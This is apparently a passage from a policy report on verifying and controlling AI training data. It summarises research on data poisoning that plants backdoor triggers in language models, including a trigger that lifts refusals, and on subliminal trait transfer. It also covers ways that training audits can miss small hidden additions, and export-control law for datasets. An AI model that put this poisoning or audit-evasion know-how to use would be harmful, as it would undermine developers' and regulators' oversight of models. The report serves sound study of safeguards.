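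Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the pre-training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models were trained on more clean data, as is normal practice. The researchers trained 72 models in all, repeating each combination three times.

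The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of 50 after the trigger as a successful attack. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200. Researchers had previously mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to poison, but the number of documents seems to matter instead.

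For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. If the other documents were of similar length, about 1.6 in every million documents were among the 250, and an inspector who read 4,000 at random would have a 0.6% chance of seeing one. A 10% sample would almost certainly include some, probably about 25, but the software scanning it would have to recognise them.

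Planting that many poisoned documents looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of the Dolma corpus. That is well over a thousand times the share that was enough in their experiments.

The team also fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. This is a concern for commissioned training data, because a contractor hired to write examples could insert poisoned ones without tampering with the web.

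Several caveats apply to the figure of 250. Random tokens are easy to filter out once someone thinks to look for them. The largest model was small by current standards, and the experiment did not test whether the backdoor would survive the post-training that commercial models receive. In a separate test, where the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect. More complicated behaviours might also need more documents.

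Another limitation is that the experiment tested sabotage, while a government might be more worried about what a model can do. Teaching a model to produce gibberish after a code word is very different from teaching it virology, and nothing in these results suggests that 250 documents would be enough for that. Other experiments address more directly whether developers can usefully remove hazardous biology from a corpus.

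### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Poisoned documents at least contain something a reader could find. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that shows no sign of it. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

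Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment at the University of Chicago and found that the effect was real but fragile. They generated 10,000 examples per dataset and discarded any that contained anything except three-digit numbers and separators. They then asked the student 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each. In one series with Qwen, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% before training to 50.4% after.

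That result depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. The researchers had trained the student with Qwen's usual prompt, which names the model and its maker. When they tested it without that prompt, the share fell to 12.9%. When they both trained and tested the student with a prompt calling it ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%.

The effect also depended on the training method. The team mostly used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the team retrained all the weights. Preferences for some animals never transferred, and another open model, Llama 3.1, showed no effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. They could not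 check whether the same explanation holds for OpenAI's models, because the company does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

Even a fragile effect is a problem for an inspector, because no keyword list or content classifier would flag a list of numbers. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to the tokens on which the teacher's and the student's predictions differ, and found that masking those tokens during training removed the effect. But to find those tokens, an inspector would need to know which model produced the data and how it was prompted. The numbers do not show this, and California's disclosure would reveal at most that the developer had used synthetic data.

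## Can anyone prove what a model was trained on?

An inspector who receives every file before training starts still has to trust the developer to use those files and no others. A dishonest developer could hand over a clean corpus and train on a different one, or add a few extra files at the last moment. Once training starts, the inspector has to rely on the traces it leaves on the chips, in the developer's saved files and in the finished model.

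Researchers describe proving what a model was trained on as a contest between a prover and a verifier. The prover trains the model and wants to show that the training followed the rules. The verifier, usually a regulator or another government, wants to know whether it did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes that the prover will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Since the prover controls the machines and the records, the verifier needs evidence that the prover could not have made up afterwards.

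### Snapshots of a model in training

In Shavit's scheme, that evidence comes from the chips. A large model does not fit into the memory of a single chip, so each chip holds a slice of the weights, and every step of training changes that slice. The chip's built-in software would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the slice into the developer's storage. It would also keep a hash of the copy in a place the developer could not alter. The moments would be random because a developer who could predict them could load a different model just beforehand.

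An inspector can learn nothing from a slice of several million numbers alone, but the starting weights, the training settings, the data and the order in which the data was used determine those numbers almost exactly. The developer would therefore have to keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings and full copies of the weights saved at intervals, called checkpoints. For each slice, the inspector would ask for the transcript of the training that produced it. To pass, a false transcript would have to lead to the same millions of numbers.

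A developer might still tamper with or hide some chips. Inspectors would therefore examine a random sample, checking the serial numbers against a register of owners, reading the logs and looking for physical damage. Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days, if each chip took a snapshot every ten days on average. The figures below are for a company with 100,000 H100 chips.

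| Computing used in the forbidden run | Chips to inspect per year |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ operations (GPT-3, a model from 2020) | 24,300 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations | 60 |

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover training runs of roughly 10²⁵ operations worldwide, assuming ten million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

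Small training runs are harder to detect than large ones, which is a problem for monitoring specialised data. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, eight chips working for a day would leave 0.8 snapshots on average, and none in 45% of cases. In those cases, an inspector who examined every chip in the company would find no snapshot of the run. Shavit excludes small-scale training from the scheme, including the fine-tuning of existing models. Policing all of it would require monitoring people's personal computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable.

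The scheme also needs security features that many chips lack, and developers had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips by 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates weight logging on individual chips as moderately feasible, with a timescale of one to five years.

### Re-running parts of the training

Shavit left open how an inspector would tell a true transcript from a false one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a set of tests. They use the term proof of training data for any procedure by which a developer convinces an inspector which data produced a given model. The most obvious procedure is to repeat the entire training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues repeat only small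 parts:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item in the dataset and combines the hashes into a single number, the seed. The seed determines the model's random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data.
2. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way, as most developers do anyway.
3. The developer gives the inspector the transcript. The inspector recalculates the seed from the data and checks that it produces the reported starting weights and order.
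4. For every segment of training between two checkpoints, the inspector tests whether the model shows signs of having just seen the data listed for that segment.
5. The inspector picks a few segments, either at random or because they look suspicious, and repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next. Because of small random differences between runs on the same hardware, the result only has to match approximately.

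The seed makes it hard to fabricate a training history afterwards, because changing a single bit of one document completely changes the order of the training data, which then no longer fits the checkpoints. Without the seed, a developer could claim that training started from weights that were already nearly finished, or design artificial data that pushes the model towards a chosen result.

The fourth step uses an effect that Choi and colleagues discovered, which is that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just seen. They measure this with the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts a text badly. For a given document and checkpoint,

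memorisation = average loss on documents kept out of training − loss on this document.

This value rises sharply at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on the document, then slowly declines. If the developer claims that a document was in segment 12, the rise should appear at the end of segment 12. Individual documents vary a good deal, but testing 1% of the documents in each segment gives a clear pattern. These tests need about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, because the inspector only has to run the model, not train it. Re-running segments takes additional computing.

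For the main experiments, the researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens of web text and saved 18 checkpoints. They also examined published checkpoints of models with up to one billion weights from Pythia, a family of open models. The overfitting effect was clearer in larger models. The researchers then tried to cheat their own tests.

| Attempt to cheat | How the tests exposed it |
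|---|---|
| Joining two training runs, to hide the early part of the second | The weights jumped abruptly, and the model had no memory of the earlier segments |
| Inventing intermediate checkpoints by averaging two real ones | The usual overfitting was missing |
| Leaving out 5%, 50% or 95% of the declared data in a segment | Too few documents showed the expected rise |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment: 5% more in the form of computer code, or 50% more web text | The weights moved unusually far, and re-running the segment gave a different result |

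The last attempt matters most for controlling data, and it is the hardest to detect. The overfitting test missed it completely, because an inspector can test only the documents the developer has listed. The test can show that the developer used a particular document, but not that they used nothing else.

Re-running reveals extra data if the inspector picks the right segment. If a run has 1,000 segments and the forbidden data is in one of them, re-running ten at random gives a 1% chance of finding it. A large addition causes an unusual change in the weights, so the inspector can see where to look. Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data in a few segments would go undetected, and that a developer might disguise a larger amount by training more gently than reported. Their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, so it would probably miss the 250 poisoned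 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more optimistic, saying that re-running parts of a training run can verify practically all of its properties, including the data. That may be true for most of the data, but it is hard to reconcile with the results for small additions.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving grades. The model generates much of its own training data in the process, so there is no complete dataset to hash in advance, and the seed no longer provides protection. This gap is serious because developers use many commissioned tasks in this kind of training.

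The method also requires the developer to show an inspector its data, weights and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. To protect them, Shavit proposes using a small computing cluster that both sides have checked and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer would at first hand over only hashes of the files. It would later load the files themselves onto the cluster, which would run the tests and release only the verdict.

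### The last ten per cent

The weakness with small additions affects nearly every method in this field. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed more than 20 methods and interviewed 18 experts. They conclude that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. But they limit this conclusion to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

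They note in a footnote that a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data is within their scope, but a rule about 100% of it may not be, because a developer could break that rule with only a small amount of computing. Inspectors who work with random samples and approximate measurements may not be able to tell such a violation from statistical noise.

For a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the unchecked 10% would be 1.5 trillion tokens, and a specialised dataset is tiny in comparison. Suppose a laboratory's measurements of virus properties come to 100 million tokens, or 0.0007% of the corpus. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a model with seven billion weights on them once would take

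6 × 7 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is about three hours on one H100. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours available every day, and the inspector would be looking for three of them.

Baker and colleagues include a limit on training military models with weapons data among their examples of possible rules, but they acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow purposes. So although specialised datasets are easier to define and guard than broad corpora, their use in training is harder to detect. Verification based on computing power is better suited to rules about the bulk of a corpus, such as a duty to put web text through an agreed filter, than to a ban on particular files.

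An inspector could also ask where the data came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could trace a random sample of its data to a position in a public dataset, to a supplier who confirms the sale, or to the program that generated it. That would expose a developer who had invented a large part of its declared corpus, but a small forbidden file would rarely turn up in the sample. The developer could also disguise the file, as Baker and colleagues note with the example of biological sequences.

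### Signed records from the chip

The size of the training run would matter less if inspectors could trust the chips to record everything. Hardware attestation is meant to provide this trust by having a chip use a built-in secret key to sign a statement of which software it has loaded. Two related features strengthen the statement: secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing, which lets several parties put secret data into a program they have all examined while the hardware prevents leaks.

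Baker and colleagues say such features could give inspectors the clearest view of how a developer uses its chips. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK AI Security Institute has tried some of them in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, but only to run confidential safety tests on models, not to check training data.

Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably break the existing versions. The developer owns the chips and has unlimited time alone with them, so Shavit also wanted inspectors to look for tampering. In *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees for AI, Aarne and Petrie (2025) explain why commercial products fall short. Chipmakers design them to withstand ordinary criminals and competitors, not governments. They also rush them to market, and buyers can't easily judge how secure they are. Rival governments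 might therefore have to design a new system together, justifying each choice to one another.

Even that system would protect specialised data less well than a broad corpus. Aarne and Petrie point out that a developer would have to compromise many chips to get around rules on developing powerful models, but only a few to get around rules on fine-tuning. They also expect some people to still have access to small amounts of unregistered computing power, and accept this because they worry most about the most powerful models.

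Even a perfect record of the training data would not show whether the data was lawful. An attestation could include a hash of the data, which an inspector could compare with the hashes of forbidden files. But changing one comma in a forbidden file changes its hash, so the two would no longer match. To catch altered files, the inspector would need to see the data itself or trust a program to examine it.

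### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof avoids the need to trust either the chips or the inspector. It lets someone show mathematically that they carried out a computation correctly, without revealing what went into it. Applied to training, it would show that a model's weights came from running a stated program on a dataset with a particular hash. The inspector would see neither the weights nor the data. The drawback is that the proof has to cover every calculation in the training run, which takes a lot of computation.

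Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, compare four earlier systems. The one with the largest model is Kaizen (2024), which takes 882 seconds to prove a single training step of an image-recognition model with 10.1 million weights. At that speed, proving all 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run by Choi and colleagues would take about half a year, without accounting for GPT-2 having 12 times as many weights. An auditor can instead repeat the training, which takes far less computation. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, did this with a method that removes the random differences between machines. They found it about 220 times more efficient than Kaizen on a similar task, but their auditor has to see the data.

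Proofs of fine-tuning work for much larger models, particularly with LoRA, which trains only a small add-on. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs that cover every part of LoRA fine-tuning, including the updates to the add-on, for models with up to 13 billion weights.

In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) also tie the proof to a fixed record of the dataset, its sources and its licences. They report that proving each training step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days if proved one after another. The paper digresses into Wi-Fi eavesdropping and gesture recognition, which casts doubt on its reliability, and another team needs to confirm the timings.

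Liang and colleagues' own system also handles a model with 13 billion weights, in an estimated 131 seconds. That estimate is the sum of separate timings for the main operations, which the team measured on artificial inputs. The developer first locks the weights by publishing a cryptographic commitment to them, and the inspector then chooses some text. The system proves how well the locked model predicts that text. This prevents the developer from preparing for the test or swapping in another model. The proof does not cover the training itself, so it does not prove anything about the training data, despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's title.

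A developer would be most likely to use a specialised dataset during fine-tuning, so these proofs help fill the gap that Baker and colleagues left, but only for models that the developer chooses to present. A company could prove that its product came from a public model and an approved dataset, yet offer no proof for a second model it had secretly trained on forbidden data. A government could require a proof before allowing a model on the market, but it would still need another way to find undeclared models.

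### Testing the finished model

Often an inspector has no transcript or proof to check, perhaps because the developer is abroad or refuses to cooperate, and must test a suspicion using only the finished model. One way to do this is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a particular item was in the model's training data. In the simplest version, the inspector checks whether the model's loss on the item is unusually low, since models tend to predict familiar text better. But a low loss is not proof, because some documents, such as a standard software licence, are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on them.

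More powerful tests allow for this by comparing the model with other models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the best, LiRA, on a much larger scale than before. They took a pool of documents from C4 and trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of the pool. For each document, they then checked whether the target model's loss was more like that of the reference models that had trained on it or those that had not. Across their experiments, they trained more than 4,000 models, each with between ten million and one billion weights.

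AUC measures the test's performance as the probability that it gives a higher score to a random document from the training data than to a random document from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For models trained with a single pass over an amount of data matched to their size, the AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. For the largest model it was 0.553, close to guessing.

The test's most confident answers were also often wrong. For a model with 140 million weights, 287 of the 1,000 documents that the test rated most likely to be training data were not. Random picks would have been wrong about 500 times, because half of the documents in the pool were training data. An inspector's pool would usually contain a smaller share. If that share were one in ten, a signal of the same strength would be right only about one time in five.

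Repetition makes the test more accurate. For a model with 44 million weights, the AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data. In another experiment, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. The test may therefore work better on specialised datasets, which are small enough that developers may well repeat them several times.

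But LiRA is far too expensive for an inspector. Each reference model costs about as much to train as the target, so 128 of them cost 128 times as much. The inspector must also know how the developer designed and trained the target. Cheaper tests don't use reference models, but Hayes and colleagues regard their own results as an upper limit on what such tests could achieve.

Tests that need less compute have a poor record. Hayes and colleagues describe several studies that reported an AUC of around 0.8, but those studies compared documents from before the model's training cut-off with newer ones. The two groups also differed in other ways, such as the events they mentioned, so a test could separate them without detecting whether the model had trained on them. When researchers drew both groups from the same source, the tests often did barely better than guessing.

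*Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual explanation that bigger models train on more data with fewer repetitions, so each document leaves a fainter trace. Researchers have responded by testing whole datasets and adding up the weak signals from many documents. This requires a second set of documents that is just like the first but that the developer certainly did not use. Such a set is hard to find for text from the public web.

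### Planted markers

The owner of an unpublished dataset can make such a set. A canary is an invented item that an owner adds to a dataset to recognise it later, much as mapmakers have sometimes added fake streets to catch people who copy their maps.

For example, an owner could write 1,000 pairs of invented records, making the two records in each pair as similar as possible. For each pair, the owner tosses a coin to decide which record goes into the dataset and which stays secret. Later, the owner compares a suspect model's loss on the two. If the model has never seen the dataset, the planted record will have the lower loss in 500 pairs, give or take about 16. If training has left even a slight trace, the planted record might have the lower loss in 550 pairs. A result at least that high would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries.

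A signal that is useless for one document can therefore be clear across a whole dataset. The owner also knows the risk of a false accusation, because the coin tosses rule out any other systematic difference between the two groups. If each customer or laboratory receives a copy with different canaries, the result also indicates whose copy leaked.

In the poisoning experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a trigger in every model they tested, which suggests that markers can work in a large corpus too. An owner could plant a harmless trigger as a marker. Checking for it would require only ordinary access to the model, whereas measuring the loss requires probabilities that many commercial services do not reveal. It is uncertain whether such a trigger would survive later training.

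Owners have to insert canaries before they release the data, so canaries cannot help with C4 or any other corpus that people have already downloaded. A thief who expects them can delete odd-looking items or rewrite the whole dataset. Someone with two differently marked copies can compare them and remove whatever does not match.

Planting fake records in scientific data has a further problem, because invented measurements realistic enough to fool a thief may also mislead honest researchers. The owner could tell trusted users which records to ignore, but that list might leak along with the data. A dataset with only a few thousand records may also have room for only a few dozen fakes, which makes their trace in a model harder to detect. The owner must also be able to query the suspect model, and a foreign military laboratory is unlikely to allow that.

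## When does export-control law already cover a dataset?

If inspectors can seldom prove what went into a finished model, a government has good reason to stop sensitive data before it reaches a foreign developer. Export-control law already lets governments do this for some datasets, even though the main control lists have no entry for training data. Whether a dataset is covered depends mostly on what it would help someone build.

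Much of the legal wording comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items and write them into national law. The current lists are those agreed at the group's 2025 plenary, according to its *Control Lists* page. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Brockmann sets out the tests that decide whether training data comes under these lists as "software" or as "technology".

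### Software, technology and libraries

Datasets fit the term "software" less naturally. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), which closely follows the Wassenaar lists, limits the term to programs, meaning sequences of instructions that a computer can execute. A folder of photographs contains no instructions. Under the British definition, it is hard to see how a dataset could be software by itself, though it could still need a licence as part of a software package.

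"Technology", the term for information needed to develop, produce or use a product, fits better. The British military list gives blueprints, formulae, algorithms and tables as examples, so a table of labelled radar signals could qualify. But exporters need a licence only for technology that is "required" for a listed item. The British definition limits "required" technology to the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". If a sonar is on the list because of its range, for example, "required" technology includes information on how to reach that range but not on how to paint the casing.

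The equivalent test for software is whether it is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. Brockmann notes that some states interpret this phrase more strictly than others.

On the military lists, software comes under entry ML21 and technology under ML22. ML21 includes programs for simulating weapons and programs that let unlisted equipment do the military work of listed equipment. A target-recognition program that turns a civilian drone into a military one might belong to the second group. ML22 covers technology required to develop, produce, operate or repair anything on the military list, including ML21 software. So if the recognition program is on the list, ML22 can also cover the dataset used to train it, and data required to develop the program needs a licence too.

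One older entry, ML17, comes close to naming datasets outright. It covers "libraries" specially designed or modified for military use with listed equipment, meaning technical databases that can improve the performance of equipment that refers to them. An example is a file of foreign radars' frequencies and pulse patterns, which a military aircraft's warning receiver uses to identify threats. Global Affairs Canada's munitions list has the same heading. The definition suits data that equipment looks up while it is working. If a developer trains a model on the same file and installs only the model, lawyers could argue over whether the equipment still "refers" to the file.

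### Classifying three datasets

Brockmann's observation that labelling reveals purpose, mentioned earlier in connection with ship recordings, is meant as practical help with these tests. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it would rarely be "required" for a weapon, even if the finished model would need a licence. Raw data is usually similar. But once someone has chosen, labelled and packaged the data for a task, an official can compare the labels with the functions on the control list. An exporter could work through the following questions:

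1. Has the data already been lawfully published? If so, it is usually exempt.
2. Which listed item, if any, would it help someone to develop, produce or operate?
3. Is it peculiarly responsible for the features that put that item on the list, or is it a military library?
4. If not, does the exporter know of a prohibited end use, or has the government given a warning about one?

Suppose a company has 100,000 unpublished street photographs from several cities. They would help develop delivery robots, maps and driving aids, none of which needs to be on an export-control list. Even if an arms maker could use them, they are not peculiarly responsible for any weapon's performance. The lists therefore don't restrict their export, although personal-data rules may apply to faces and number plates. The company might still need a licence if the buyer were the army of a country under an arms embargo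 and wanted the photographs for a guidance system. Authorities could disagree about how much the company should have known about such a buyer.

Now suppose the company's staff draw a box around every military vehicle in the photographs and label it with the exact model. This is the hardest of the three cases. One authority might decide that the labels are "required", because a program learns from them to tell one tank from another, and such a program belongs on the military list when it is made for a weapon sight. Another might reply that any enthusiast could have added the labels, that news agencies and war-crimes investigators also want to identify tanks, and that different pictures would have worked just as well. The definition does not settle whether data must be hard to replace to be "peculiarly responsible".

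Who the customer is may settle the matter. Brockmann points out that many arms producers label their own training data or commission datasets to their specifications, which makes the purpose much easier to establish. If a manufacturer of drone sights ordered the labels, the first authority has the better case. If the company sells the dataset to anyone, the second authority does. Brockmann accepts that controls cannot cover every widely useful dataset without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. The company could also export the unlabelled photographs and let the buyer label them abroad.

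The last dataset consists of radar returns, the echoes a radar picks up, recorded by a guided missile's seeker during test flights. The seeker is a listed military item. The recordings show how aircraft and decoys appear on the seeker's radar, information an engineer would need to train better guidance software. They are unpublished, and nobody without the missile could make them. ML22 would almost certainly apply, and ML17 might also apply if somebody arranged the recordings as a table of target signatures for the missile to use.

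Even here, export-control law does not cover the data merely because a weapon recorded it. If the seeker had recorded only rain, one authority might treat the file as weather data, but another might object that the background noise reveals how sensitive the seeker is.

### The American rules

The United States splits export control between two sets of regulations. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover weapons and other "defense articles", and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones.

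The ITAR term is "technical data". eCFR's *Technical data*, the federal government's online text of the definition, lists information "required for the design, development, production" of a defense article, or for operating, testing, repairing or modifying one. This information can take the form of photographs. The definition also covers classified information about defense articles, anything under an invention secrecy order (which keeps a patent application secret) and software directly related to defense articles. It excludes general principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, basic marketing descriptions and certain telemetry (readings a spacecraft sends back). The missile recordings would be technical data, but the plain street photographs would not.

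The EAR term is "technology", which means much the same as it does on the British list. The Commerce Control List determines which technology needs a licence for which destination. Unlisted American technology usually belongs to a residual class, EAR99, which needs a licence only for certain destinations, buyers or uses.

Both definitions depend on what the information is, regardless of who or what produced it. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, text written by a model can therefore need a licence, just as an engineer's drawing can. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about defense articles. With help from an ITAR expert, it judged that every model gave out information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. Nobody tested whether the answers were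 correct by building anything from them. Even so, a company that generates synthetic training data on military engineering could hold controlled information without buying or copying any. Just Security also notes that neither department had issued authoritative guidance on such output.

Showing controlled data to a foreign employee can also be a deemed export. Employers usually handle this with a technology control plan, under which they screen staff, restrict and log access, and conduct regular audits. Defence companies and universities have long used such plans. They are practical for a specialised dataset on a company's own servers but unworkable for a web crawl.

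Nuclear weapons data is regulated much more strictly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data. Under the 1954 revision, it covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, or the use of these materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified the data or removed it from the category. People often call this information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher worked it out without government help. Passing it to an uncleared person inside the United States can be a crime, so a prosecutor does not have to show an export. A private firm's dataset of simulated nuclear explosions could therefore be restricted as soon as the firm created it.

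This largely supports Flynn's conclusion in the 2020 CSET brief that existing rules already covered militarily sensitive datasets. The conclusion holds for the missile recordings and nuclear data, but it is doubtful for the labelled tank data, which is sensitive mainly because of what a buyer might do with it.

### A control on training software

The United States has also tried a control aimed directly at machine learning, although it covered a tool and not the data. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) took effect on 6 January 2020. It required a licence for every destination except Canada for software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial pictures. The software had to do all of the following:

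- let a user pick out objects such as vehicles or houses on screen, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore
- adjust the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples
- train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, on the examples
- find objects in other imagery by matching their rotational pattern

The rule did not cover a program that lacked any one of these features, such as one that used typed commands instead of a graphical interface. The first step also produces a labelled training dataset, which the rule did not mention. An exporter who could not send the program to a customer might still have been able to send the examples collected with it, unless another rule covered them.

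The control was temporary and would lapse after a year unless the bureau extended it. In the meantime, the government planned to propose a permanent version to the Wassenaar states. The bureau extended the control in January 2021 and again in January 2022. Export Compliance Daily (2022) explained that any further extension would need the approval of the bureau's under secretary on grounds of national security or foreign policy. The bureau's table of temporary controls, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* (2025), shows the software moving to EAR99 on 6 January 2023 unless the bureau reclassified it or renewed the control. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, checked in June 2026, gives the same date and lists no amendment after January 2022. The control therefore appears to have lapsed in January 2023, which leaves the ordinary restrictions on end users and destinations.

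### South Korea's licence for a map

South Korea goes further and controls one dataset by name, its detailed national map. Article 16 of its spatial data act forbids taking the government's survey maps or photographs abroad without permission. If the data could harm national security, a committee that includes the defence ministry and the intelligence service must approve the export.

Google wanted the map at a scale of 1:5,000, at which one centimetre represents 50 metres. South Korea refused in 2007 and 2016 because the data might expose military sites, then gave conditional approval in February 2026. The Jakarta Post's *South Korea set to finally a get fully functioning Google Maps* (2026) reports that Google must process the data on servers in South Korea and may export only navigation data that the government has already approved. The export excludes contour lines and other sensitive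 information, according to Manila Bulletin's *South Korea allows Google to export map data after years of frustration* (2026).

On 13 November 2026, South Korea's government announced that Google had met the security requirements. According to The Korea Times' *Google complies with Korea's security requirements for high-precision map data* (2026), Google had built a separate control system for South Korea that blocks app updates if they might reveal restricted coordinates. It had also agreed to use, without alteration, satellite images that the national mapping agency had processed for security. The Straits Times' *South Korea says Google has removed Korean coordinates from maps under export* (2026) adds that Google had removed latitude and longitude for South Korean territory from Google Maps and Google Earth, and would also remove Street View pictures in and around military sites. The government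 can suspend or revoke the permit for serious breaches.

This licence is easier to enforce than most data controls would be. The government made the map, can define it by its scale, and knows which company has permission to export it. Officials can check several of the conditions by opening Google Maps. Maps also go out of date, so Google will need new data whenever roads change. Losing the permit would therefore hurt Google, even though it would not bring back the data already abroad. A government would have much less leverage over the licensee if the dataset stayed useful for decades.

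Before the approval, Lee argued in *South Korea Should Reform Outdated and Protectionist Mapping Data Restrictions* that the control mainly protected domestic companies. South Korean firms already used the 1:5,000 maps, and people around the world could open those firms' apps, so Lee saw no added security in withholding the data from foreign firms. That argument is strong for what an app displays but weaker for the underlying files, which would be far more convenient for planning an attack or training a model than thousands of views on a phone screen.

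Lee also suggests that the law's phrase "maps, etc." might cover AI models trained on the protected data, but no court has decided whether it does. The act uses the phrase for maps and other publications made from the government's surveys. A model is not obviously a publication, though the question would be harder for a model that could reproduce the map in detail.

### Published data and free speech

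South Korea can license its map because it never released the full files without conditions. How easily publication ends a control depends on the regime, and the two American regimes define "public" differently. Under the EAR, posting data on an open website makes it public. eCFR's *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* confirms that the ITAR also exempt public-domain information. However, that information must have become public through particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries or university research of the kind that scientists ordinarily publish. Ordinary websites are not listed, but release in any form counts if the responsible government department has approved it.

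In January 2023, players of the online game *War Thunder* posted pages from F-16 fighter manuals on the game's forum. A crawler that reached those pages before the moderators deleted them could have collected material that was still ITAR technical data, even though it had been posted publicly. In theory, a general corpus can therefore contain files that its holder is not allowed to export, and the holder would have almost no chance of finding them.

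Governments exempt public information partly because controlling it would be futile. In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of free speech is another reason. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before publication. In the 1990s the State Department treated encryption software as a munition and told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, that he would need a licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before the court ruled again. In 2000 another appeals court agreed, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

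Courts have been more willing to allow restrictions on information about weapons. In 1979 a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, although the writer had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. In 2013 the State Department ordered the group Defense Distributed to take files for 3D-printed guns off its website. In 2016 an appeals court refused to suspend the restriction while the group's lawsuit continued, citing the public interest in national security.

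These cases leave the legal status of training data uncertain. Other programmers could read and discuss Bernstein's program, but a million labelled radar echoes are meant for a machine, and a court might not regard them as speech. If it did, it would probably be hostile to a rule requiring a licence to publish them.

The EAR leave a large gap in their control of unclassified data, because an owner can usually end the control by posting the data online. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) proposed redefining "technical data" and "public domain" so that publishing technical data without authorisation would not put it in the public domain. Critics saw this as a prior restraint, and the department left it out of the rule it issued the following year. Export control is therefore most dependable when the owner of a dataset also wants to keep it secret.

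### Penalties for sending technical data abroad

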